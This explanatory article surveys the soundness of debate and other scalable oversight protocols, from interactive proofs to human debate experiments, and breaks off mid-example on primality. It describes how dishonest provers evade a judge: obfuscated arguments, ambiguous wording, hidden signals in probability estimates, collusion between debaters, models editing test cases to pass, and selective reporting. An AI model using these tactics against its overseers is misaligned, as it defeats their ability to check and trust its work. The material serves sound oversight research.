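# Soundness of Debate and Other Scalable Oversight Protocols Against Dishonest Provers

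## What does it mean for an oversight protocol to be sound?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI model whose work is too long or too difficult for its supervisors to check in full. Researchers design protocols, which are fixed rules about what the model must submit, what the checker may ask and when the checker accepts. Much of the theory comes from interactive proofs, a part of computational complexity theory developed in the 1980s that studies how a weak but trustworthy machine can question a powerful one that may cheat.

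*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a language model that drafts laws or long legal contracts. The client needs every passage to be right, since even a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and only human judgment can settle whether a passage is right. But nobody can afford to have lawyers read the whole document each time the model writes one, especially during training, where a full reading would yield a single training label. Large changes to a codebase raise the same problem.

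The model is called the *prover*, a capable, untrusted party that makes a claim (such as "this contract does what the client asked") and argues for it. The *verifier*, or *judge*, is a weaker, trusted party, either a person or a machine, that accepts or rejects the claim. A *dishonest prover* is any prover that argues for a false claim, using any strategy, whether or not it intends to deceive. For example, a model that misreads the client's instructions and then defends its draft is a dishonest prover.

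Sometimes the prover can support a claim with a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that is easier to check than to find. For example, two factors certify that a very large number is not prime, and the verifier can multiply them in a moment even if finding them took years. Two contradictory clauses similarly certify that a contract is faulty, but nothing equally short certifies that a contract has no faults, which is the claim the reviewer cares about. For claims like this, the verifier needs another method, such as questioning the prover or listening to an opponent.

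### Completeness and soundness

A protocol has to satisfy two requirements. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim can get it accepted. *Soundness* means that no dishonest prover in a stated class can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. The *soundness error* is the highest probability with which a dishonest prover succeeds. In symbols, a protocol has completeness c and soundness error s if

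- for every true claim, some honest strategy makes the verifier accept with probability at least c;
- for every false claim, every dishonest strategy makes the verifier accept with probability at most s.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) set c to 1, so an honest prover never loses by chance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow any c above one half and any s below one half.

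Completeness and soundness are each trivial to achieve alone. A reviewer who signs every contract unread has a complete protocol, since no true claim ever fails, and one who rejects every contract has a sound protocol, with a soundness error of zero. The difficulty is achieving both within the verifier's limited resources.

Completeness requires only one strategy that works, so a prover with a true claim can still lose by arguing badly without violating completeness. Soundness must hold against every strategy in the class, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is a much stronger guarantee than a judge catching most of the liars in an experiment, because those liars may not have been very skilled.

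The soundness error limits how often the verifier accepts a false claim. The share of accepted claims that are false is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many of the submitted claims are false. Suppose a protocol has a soundness error of 5% and perfect completeness, and a model submits 1,000 claims, of which 900 are false. The verifier accepts the 100 true claims and, on average, up to 45 false ones, so nearly a third of the claims it accepts may be false.

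Soundness constrains only the verdict. Many different arguments usually lead to the same correct verdict, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what a model can do with its freedom to choose among them. In the protocol they analyse, the prover reports a long series of probability estimates, and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies. A prover can shift its estimates within that tolerance to convey information about an unrelated matter. The total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the prover keeps winning. A sound protocol can therefore produce the right answer and still leave the judge with other beliefs that the model selected.

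### Lowering the error by repetition

Probabilistic proof systems always carry some chance of error. Goldreich (2007) notes in the survey *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that this error has an explicit bound and that repetition lowers it. Suppose a check misses a false claim half the time. The verifier runs it 10 times, with fresh random choices each time, and accepts only if every run passes. A false claim passes all 10 runs with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. Twenty runs bring this below one in a million. Chen and colleagues use the same method to reduce the soundness error of a building block to 2^−σ for any chosen σ, which takes σ times as much communication and computing.

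Requiring every run to pass suits a protocol in which honest provers never fail. If an honest prover wins a single run only two times in three, it passes ten runs in a row less than 2% of the time, so the protocol gains soundness but loses completeness. Taking the majority verdict avoids this. If a dishonest prover wins one run in three, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability 7/27, about 26%, and the majority of eleven runs with probability about 12%. Soundness improves more slowly than when every run must pass, but the protocol also becomes less likely to reject an honest prover. Running all the copies at once is harder to analyze, because the prover sees questions from every run before it finishes answering any of them and could coordinate its answers. *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems* (Goldreich, 2025) shows that the analysis of the majority rule in this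 setting reduces to that of the simpler rule that all runs must accept.

How much repetition helps depends on how likely a single check is to miss a false claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the example of a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random and checks it against the records. With J requirements on the list, a false claim fails the check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model answers. If J = 100 and there is a single conflict, the organizer needs 459 independent draws to bring the chance of missing it below 1%, whereas checking all 100 requirements once would be certain to find it. Spot checks save work only when a false claim has to be wrong in many places, or when something directs the verifier to the flaw.

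Multiplying one half by itself ten times is valid only if passing one run gives a false claim no better chance in the next. If a reviewer chooses half of the contract at random and reads that same half ten times, the error stays at one half. Repetition also doesn't help if the model can guess in advance which half the reviewer will choose, or if the judge has the same blind spot in every run. The runs don't have to be fully independent, though. Zhang and colleagues require that each check have a known chance of exposing a false claim given everything that has happened in the dialogue so far. Under that condition the bounds still multiply, even if the model adapts its answers and the reviewer adapts the questions.

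### Human judgment as an oracle

The classical theorems on interactive proofs apply to computations with a precise mathematical specification. Nobody can write such a specification for how a lawyer decides that a clause is fair. Theorists therefore treat each human judgment as the output of an *oracle*, a device that answers questions and whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The task becomes a computation that consults the oracle at certain steps, and the aim is a protocol in which the verifier consults it far less often than the full computation would.

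Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain that when the verifier puts a question to the oracle, in practice a human rater has to answer it. When a prover does so, the model only predicts, from its training, what a human would answer. The human work a protocol requires therefore depends on how many questions the verifier asks, however many the provers ask. The oracle can also represent sources other than human raters. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) let it be a physician's opinion on a set of medical records, a laboratory test on a drug candidate or a web search.

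This picture involves two idealizations. First, some models let the oracle answer randomly because human judgment is noisy, and Holland and colleagues, following the 2023 debate paper, assume that its answers are independent even when a question is repeated. But people who hear the same question twice will often make the same mistake twice. Second, and more fundamentally, the oracle's answers define what is correct in the work on debate and in that of Chen and colleagues. If a lawyer would call an unfair clause fair, the clause counts as fair within the theorem. Zhang and colleagues instead make the human the verifier, who may make mistakes when checking a claim whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

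### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two models argue opposing sides before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way of overseeing AI models, and complexity theorists have since proved that it can let a judge settle questions far harder than the judge could settle alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and a second model, reviewing the code, objects that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library function. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can then decide the debate by looking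 up the version, without having read the program. In this process, called *recursive decomposition*, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until the judge can decide one directly.

Unlike random spot checks, debate includes a second model with an incentive to find the flaw, but it also assumes more. Chen and colleagues object that debate works only if training gives both models the right incentives, the two are equally able, and one of them is truthful. They regard the last condition as the most worrying.

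*Consultancy* is debate without an opponent. One model, which may have been assigned the wrong answer, argues before a judge, who can question it. Experimenters introduced it as a baseline for measuring what debate adds, but Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to accept an answer from a single model is in the same position as the judge.

### What the word "sound" leaves open

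Two theorems can both conclude that a protocol is sound and promise quite different things.

Soundness guarantees may differ in how much computing power they allow a cheating prover. *Statistical soundness* holds against provers with unlimited computing power, while *computational soundness* holds only against provers with bounded computing power, typically because cheating would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Every actual AI model has bounded computing power, so computational soundness may be enough if the problem really is infeasible and the model has no more computing power than the theorem allows. Settling for this weaker guarantee can also make a protocol more efficient, and Chen and colleagues obtain shorter conversations and a faster verifier this way.

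In debate, the honest side's computing power matters just as much. A guarantee that a truthful debater can always win is of little use if winning takes an impractically long computation. The 2018 proposal put no limit on either debater's computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras keep the dishonest debater unlimited but give the honest one a strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The prover-estimator protocol of 2025, in which one model breaks down a claim and the other assigns probabilities to the parts, limits both sides, and the honest estimator does not need much more computation than its opponent.

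Guarantees also differ in the questions they cover. A *worst-case* guarantee holds for every question, while an *average-case* guarantee holds only on average over some distribution of questions. Suppose a dishonest prover succeeds on 1% of 10,000 questions. It might have a 1% chance on each, or it might always succeed on the same 100 and never on the others. The average is the same either way, but in the second case a model that can recognize the 100 questions can lie only when it will succeed. An average-case guarantee may also stop holding once users start asking different questions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate with a worst-case one. They grant that the average-case guarantee is enough for a more modest purpose, because debaters who maximize their expected winnings under it end up honest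 on all but a small fraction of the training questions.

The remaining difference arises only where there is an opponent, and it concerns whether the honest strategy may depend on the dishonest one. Under a *dominant-strategy* guarantee, a single honest strategy does well against every dishonest strategy. Under a *Stackelberg* guarantee, each dishonest strategy has some honest reply that does well against it, but the reply may differ from one dishonest strategy to another. (The name comes from games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds.) In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who sees the opponent's move first can always win, but no single move beats all the others.

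The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives only a Stackelberg guarantee, because their proof constructs the honest estimator by playing the prover repeatedly against itself, which requires the prover's strategy to be fixed first. If the prover later changes its strategy, the theorem still guarantees that a good reply exists, but someone has to train it. The 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues has a dominant strategy for each side. They add that training towards such strategies is much more stable and tractable in practice, which is plausible, but their theorems do not establish it.

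| Protocol | Dishonest prover's computing power | Questions covered | Honest opponent's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) | Unlimited | Each one | Same against every prover |
| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) | Bounded | On average | May depend on the prover's |
| Debate protocol of Li and colleagues | Unlimited | Each one | Same against every prover |
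| Single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues | Unlimited or bounded, by protocol | Each one | No opponent |
| Human review by repeated checks (Zhang and colleagues) | Unlimited | Each one | No opponent |

Every row has further conditions on the task or the judge, so a stronger entry does not by itself mean a better protocol.

### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose the judge in one of these protocols has accepted a model's contract. Whether the client can rely on the contract depends on three separate things.

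Whether a protocol is sound is a mathematical question. Proving soundness means bounding the chance that the judge accepts a false claim, given the rules, the class of provers and the judge's assumed behaviour. Experiments can refute a claim of soundness by revealing a lie that wins, but they cannot establish soundness, because it covers strategies that no experimenter has tried.

Most of the theorems assume a judge who answers each question correctly, or whose errors are limited and unsystematic, but a real judge may not behave this way. Zhang and colleagues observe that a check that takes an algorithm little computation can be hard for a person. Anyone can compare two entries in a schedule, but verifying a long proof in one sitting may exceed a reviewer's attention, knowledge or time. Only measurements on actual judges can show whether they meet this assumption, and the results for one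 group of people, or for one model acting as judge, may not carry over to another.

An output is *accepted* if it passes the check and *valid* if it meets the requirement that the check stands for. An accepted output can be invalid even when the protocol is sound and the judge makes no mistakes. Li and colleagues mention models that, in slightly misconfigured training environments, edited the test cases so that they always passed instead of solving the programming task. The claim "all tests pass" was then true, and a sound protocol would have accepted it. In their other example, which involves no tampering, a research agent calculates hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and reports the most surprising one. A judge who verifies every number in the paper will find them all correct but miss the selective reporting, because the instructions didn't rule it out.

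## What can a weak judge verify when two models argue?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question, and each commits to an answer of its own choice, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the debater who said the most useful true thing. Developers would train a model by having it play this game against itself, and the model could then answer questions without a debate.

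Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after two statements would choose Bali without thinking of the passport, and one who stopped after three would choose Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The debate therefore continues until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind.

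The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons its line, say by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. The full case for Bali is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees one branch of it. That branch is informative because each debater had a reason to steer towards the other's weakest point. Seeing only one branch also means that refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, even if all the others stand. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unnatural and to keep believing an emotionally convincing point after catching the same debater in a misleading one.

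### Why debate reaches PSPACE

To see how far such a game could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, and assumed that both debaters play perfectly. Without debaters, H can settle only the questions it can answer alone. If one prover may submit a certificate x, H can settle any question of the form "is there an x that passes the check?", written ∃x H(q, x), where q is the question. These questions make up the class NP. With an opponent who may reply y, the form becomes

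∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that the prover has an opening statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers the whole class *PSPACE*.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the computer can reuse its memory, it may run for exponentially many steps. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. A computer could try every possible game, remembering only the current one, but this would take an astronomical amount of time.

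The proof is short because it relies on a standard theorem of complexity theory. For every problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time H turns "is the answer yes?" into a formula of alternating "there is" and "for all". The debater arguing for "yes" can win whatever the other does if the formula is true, and the other debater can if it is false, so the winner under perfect play reveals the answer. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can search through all possible debates one at a time, so debate with this kind of judge cannot decide anything beyond PSPACE.

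Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also point out that the theorem's judge, though limited, never makes a mistake.

### Finding one wrong step among 1,024

A ledger with 1,024 lines, each adding to or subtracting from a balance, is a computation of 1,024 steps. The prover claims a final balance, and its opponent says the figure is wrong. The judge has time to check only one line.

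In each round, the prover states the balance at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and the opponent says which half contains a mistake. The next round deals only with that half. If the prover got step 700 wrong but calculated correctly from the wrong balance afterwards, the debate goes as follows.

| Round | Steps in dispute | Midpoint | Prover's balance there | Half the opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
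| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | Right | Second |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 768 | Wrong | First |
| 3 | 513–768 | 640 | Right | Second |
| 4 | 641–768 | 704 | Wrong | First |
| 5 | 641–704 | 672 | Right | Second |
| 6 | 673–704 | 688 | Right | Second |
| 7 | 689–704 | 696 | Right | Second |
| 8 | 697–704 | 700 | Wrong | First |
| 9 | 697–700 | 698 | Right | Second |
| 10 | 699–700 | 699 | Right | Second |

Only step 700 remains. The judge takes the prover's balance after step 699, works out the next line and gets a different figure from the prover's.

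Lying about the midpoints doesn't help the prover. Every disputed stretch begins with a correct balance and ends with a false one. If the midpoint is correct, this is also true of the second half, and if the midpoint is false, it is true of the first half. Either way, a stretch half as long contains a mistake, and after ten rounds that stretch is a single step. An honest prover gives correct balances throughout, so its last step passes the check whichever halves the opponent picks.

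The judge checks only one step, but the opponent has to run all 1,024 itself because it needs the correct balance at every midpoint. If the opponent picked halves at random instead, it would reach step 700 in one debate out of 1,024. In all the others, the debate would end on a step that the prover performed correctly, and the judge would accept the false result. The soundness error would be 1,023/1,024, even with the same rules and the same flawless judge.

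Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the primes below a huge number. The prover states how many primes there are in a range and in each half of it, and the opponent disputes one half. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single number is left, which the judge tests. A hundred rounds are enough for a computation of 2^100 steps. But no real opponent could carry out a computation that long. The theorem covers this case only because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

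Bisection also requires every step to have one correct outcome. In a simulation that involves chance, a dishonest prover could choose the random events so that each is plausible but the overall result is extremely unlikely, and no single step would reveal the deception. Irving and colleagues left finding a natural protocol for such simulations as an open problem.

### The 2018 experiment

Language models were too weak to hold a debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the image and the judge did not. Each debater claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel of the handwriting until the judge had seen four or six in total. They could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognize digits from a few random pixels, and it ruled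 for whichever claimed digit looked more likely.

One debater was honest and the other lied. Both used a search algorithm rather than a trained model. The algorithm tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely. The liar could pick any of the nine wrong digits, and the honest debater was credited with a win on an image only if all nine lies failed.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar need not commit to a digit | Debate, liar commits in advance |
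|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance accounts for about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. Without that commitment, the liar can wait and choose a wrong digit that fits the revealed pixels.

Even with commitment and six pixels, the liar won on about one image in nine. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest debater looking at a 5 could see the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke, but could not show it to the judge.

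The experiment tested near-perfect play against one fixed judge, so it provides no evidence about people as judges or about what debaters learn in training. The researchers also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult, but they had only played the game informally.

### Debaters with limited computing power

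Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) address the problem of the opponent who would have to run an impossibly long computation. They consider tasks that take T steps, where T is polynomial in the size of the question. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater must win using little more computation than the task itself requires, and the judge should consult the human-judgment oracle only a few times, ideally a fixed number regardless of the task's length.

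The first protocol is bisection. An honest debater runs the computation once, and the judge consults the oracle at most once, on the last step. But at each midpoint the judge must also read the prover's report of the computation's entire memory at that moment. This is a single number in the ledger, but it might be notes on hundreds of clauses in the review of a long contract.

*Cross-examination* removes this burden. It allows the debaters and the judge to question a fresh copy of either model, one that has not seen the debate so far. For example, a model defending a contract might treat "thirty days" as calendar days in one argument and as working days in another. A fresh copy has to say which it means without knowing which answer would help. The judge may also read selected parts of the record instead of all of it. The protocol then has three steps:

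1. The prover writes out the whole computation, including its prediction of every human judgment.
2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the entries it depends on, and checks it with at most one question to a human.

For the ledger, one pointer to step 700 replaces the ten rounds.

Both protocols assume that a human judgment has a single correct answer, but a third allows for people who disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which the model must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment, so the prover states the probability that a human would say yes, such as 3/4. A random number then decides which answer the review continues with. Each debater contributes part of the number, and one honest contribution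 is enough to make it random. A dishonest prover therefore can't choose random outcomes that suit it, as it could in a simulation checked by bisection. If the opponent disputes a probability, it stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to many raters. The prover wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4.

Small errors in many probabilities can add up, so the theorem includes a number K that measures how sensitive the task is to these errors. If no probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The table lists the resources required, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses, l is the length of a question to the oracle, and O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of".

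| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination, varying human answers | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The number of queries can be very large even when it doesn't grow with T. With the constants in the published protocol, a task with K = 1 requires about 20 million answers from raters for one disputed step, because the judge has to compare probabilities to within 1/600. The theorem then guarantees that a true claim wins at least three times in five and a false one at most twice in five. Bringing the error below 1% would take a majority vote over more than a hundred debates. A practical version would presumably use rougher estimates, but the current proof would not cover it. The number of queries rises quickly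 for more sensitive tasks, which have larger K, and the protocol saves the judge work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

The researchers also wrote a version of this third theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to the documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the check covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not its memory use. Irving (2023) announced the code on a forum for Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". A mistake in the deduction is now very unlikely, so any problem is more likely to be in the theorem's assumptions.

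One of those assumptions greatly limits where the theorems apply. A person with enough time must be able to verify the answer by reading the complete argument step by step. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, but the prover still has to write it out in steps a human can check, and the opponent has to go through it.

A model may well reach its answers through efficient shortcuts learned from its training data, a case discussed in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post on the 2023 paper. Spelling out why a shortcut works might require an argument as long as the data. The human-checkable version need only be polynomially longer than the model's own reasoning, but it can still be impractically long. If its length is the cube of the model's, 10,000 steps become a trillion. Writing out only the part in dispute, and splitting it further as the debate proceeds,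 avoids this length but lets a dishonest prover hide its mistake in what researchers call an obfuscated argument.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's effort by *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to inspect to reach the correct verdict. This measure doesn't include the length of the debate.

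The basic protocol is cross-examination applied to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that computes the answer. The prover writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent then names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, with log₂(s) identifying the gate and three giving its output and inputs. That is about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates, and doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

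Some problems in PSPACE may have no circuit of manageable size, so the researchers apply the same idea to the judge's calculation. The two models first hold a debate of the 2018 kind. The prover then writes out the calculation the judge would use to decide that debate, and the opponent disputes one gate of it. The judge inspects that gate instead of reading the debate, and therefore needs to read only O(log n) bits for any problem in PSPACE, where n is the length of the question.

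A judge who inspects O(log n) bits can decide the problems in *PSPACE/poly* and no others. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer fixed advice of moderate length, which can depend on the question's length but not its content. Judges cannot do much better than this. A judge who inspects k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2^k different positions across all possible debates, so k must be at least about log n if every bit of the question can affect the answer. Letting the judge choose positions at random saves at most about three bits.

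O(log n) hides a constant, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic, as a general rule, when they say that a million-bit question requires only around 20 queries however complex the problem. If judging the original debate takes a circuit of n³ gates, the formula gives about 63 bits for the same question. That is still very few, but the figure counts bits rather than human judgments, and the paper leaves open how queries about human values would change it.

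The small number also depends on the paper's assumption that both debaters are "all-powerful". The debaters have to fill in the million gate values and find the wrong one, and the measure doesn't count that work. It is an open question whether the logarithmic bound still holds when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't analyze.

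### The honest opponent

All of these results require an opponent that can find the prover's mistake and gains by exposing it. Irving and colleagues express this as a claim on which they say the usefulness of debate depends: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

The opponent first has to be capable enough. Irving and colleagues note that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute, so they have a model debate a copy of itself. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who held no elected office but amassed enormous power by slipping phrases past legislators into laws he drafted. Catching him would have taken someone equally skilled at drafting laws and determined to stop him. A copy guarantees equal skill but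 is also likely to share the original's misconceptions, and neither debater will expose an error that both believe. Chen and colleagues developed their single-prover protocols to avoid depending on an equally capable opponent.

The opponent also needs a motive to expose lies, so the game has only one winner. Rewarding both models whenever both seem honest would let them agree on a consistent set of lies, because the judge cannot independently recognize honesty. The motive could also fade during training. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, get out of practice at exposing lies because there are none, and then lose for a while to a version that starts lying again.

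Even an able and motivated opponent might lose, because it has to convince the judge. Lying could be easier than refuting a lie if the judge already believes the lie. People tend to rate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues concede that the honest debater may need premises that both models accept and the judge rejects. They suggest using several judges and a majority vote, training judges, or finding out which questions people judge badly and avoiding those, but they don't claim that any of this would be enough.

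Irving and colleagues write that debaters could narrow a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long to one inference, which the judge can check by its form without knowing what the terms mean. They expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they ask whether one of the models might slip in a statement that only looks logical. Questions that depend on weighing many pieces of evidence are harder still, since a debate follows one line of argument. A debater can summarize the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works when the pieces simply add up, but Irving and colleagues are not sure that it works otherwise. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues also asked whether debate's central claim holds outside areas where facts are easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they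 are at persuasion and deception.

If judges do fall short, the consequences depend on how the debate fails. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and defends that admission against the other side. This outcome does no harm, whereas a successful lie could be disastrous. But debate would be useless if judges accepted such admissions too readily.

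The 2023 theorems confirm the central claim when the full argument exists in writing, a human could check every step, and the judge makes no systematic errors. Under these conditions, refuting a lie takes little more work than doing the task once, however much computing power went into the lie. For many tasks that call for a stronger model, the full argument will not exist in writing. The debaters then have to argue over subclaims that nobody has fully worked out, and both may know that one of the subclaims is false without being able to tell which.

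## How can a dishonest debater hide an error that nobody can find?

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates between people, with experts standing in for capable models. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain this choice by reasoning that if a set of rules doesn't let laypeople get honest answers from human physicists, it is unlikely to work on a model that knows more physics than anyone.

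The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Both debaters understood the right answer. The honest debater defended it, the dishonest one defended a wrong answer, and a judge who knew little physics had to pick the right one. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

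### Rules against evasion

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked. Judges recruited online rushed through the transcripts, but smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable either. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject.

The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each debater supported its position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims, and the next round covered only one of the disputed claims. The judge decided the whole debate based on the final round.

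But short claims are often ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the displacement of ice and air together increases. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the dishonest debater chose the meaning that made that step true. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, before it knew which step the opponent would attack. Human debaters can't be copied, so they went back and replayed the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

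In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed the tricks they had met and the rules they had added.

| What the dishonest debater could do | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Avoid the weak part of its argument | Each round deals with one disputed claim |
| Change the meaning of a word | Cross-examination of an earlier copy |
| Make true claims that together mislead | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
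| Keep returning to the same question | Choosing the next claim costs part of one's score |
| Say 99.99% when the right figure is 98% | The score measures the accuracy of probabilities, not who wins more often |

The charge for choosing the next claim works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. That debater can then expect to reach the flaw and earn the payments back, while a dishonest debater facing a correct argument keeps paying and finds nothing.

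### A flaw that neither side can locate

Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. As the honest debater, she was confident that both would squirt equally far without friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she cited Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure. The principle seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, and higher pressure would push the water further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

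Under the team's rules, the judge had to accept an argument if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it, even though a judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing. The team didn't want judges to weigh two large arguments against each other, because a layperson can't do that in an unfamiliar field.

Barnes and Christiano used the term *obfuscated argument* for a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, even when both know one exists. Cross-examination can't expose the flaw because the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is either. For the same reason, making the opponent an exact copy of the dishonest debater doesn't help.

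Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. It then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and the opponent can't tell which. The debater can then defend either claim, call it X, by picking a new uncertain statement B and claiming both that "if B, then X" is true and that X follows from "if B, then X". If X is true, both new claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. However often the debater repeats this, exactly one of the resulting claims is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and each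 is equally likely to be the false one. In a physics debate, A would be a plausible intermediate step that would probably hold if the debater's answer were right.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. The evidence for this is informal. Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021) that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written and reviewed a number of these arguments, and judged that a practised debater could become good at the strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later cited this work when suggesting that training is likely to lead models towards obfuscation in some settings. The human debates make that plausible, but they did not involve training a model.

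### The primality example

In the simplest example, the question is whether a number N is prime. N is the product of two large secret primes, so the correct answer is no. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, which has 617 digits.

Both debaters can quickly find out whether a number is prime without finding a factor. If a number N is prime and a is any whole number from 1 to N − 1, then dividing a^(N−1) by N always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of the same idea, takes little time even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

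The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, and the debate goes as follows:

1. If N had factors, the smaller prime factor could not exceed √N. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to √N into q intervals, each about equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that none of them does. One of these q claims is false.
2. The honest debater chooses one interval to dispute.
3. The dishonest debater divides that interval into q smaller ones and claims that none of these contains a factor either.
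4. They repeat this until the interval is small enough for the judge to check by division.

An honest debater who could choose the right interval every time would end up at the factor and would therefore have factored N. Nobody knows a fast way of doing this on an ordinary computer, and the RSA encryption system depends on its difficulty. The honest debater can only guess. If one claim among q is false, a guess is right with probability 1/q, and over d levels the probability of being right every time is

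(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = q^(−d).

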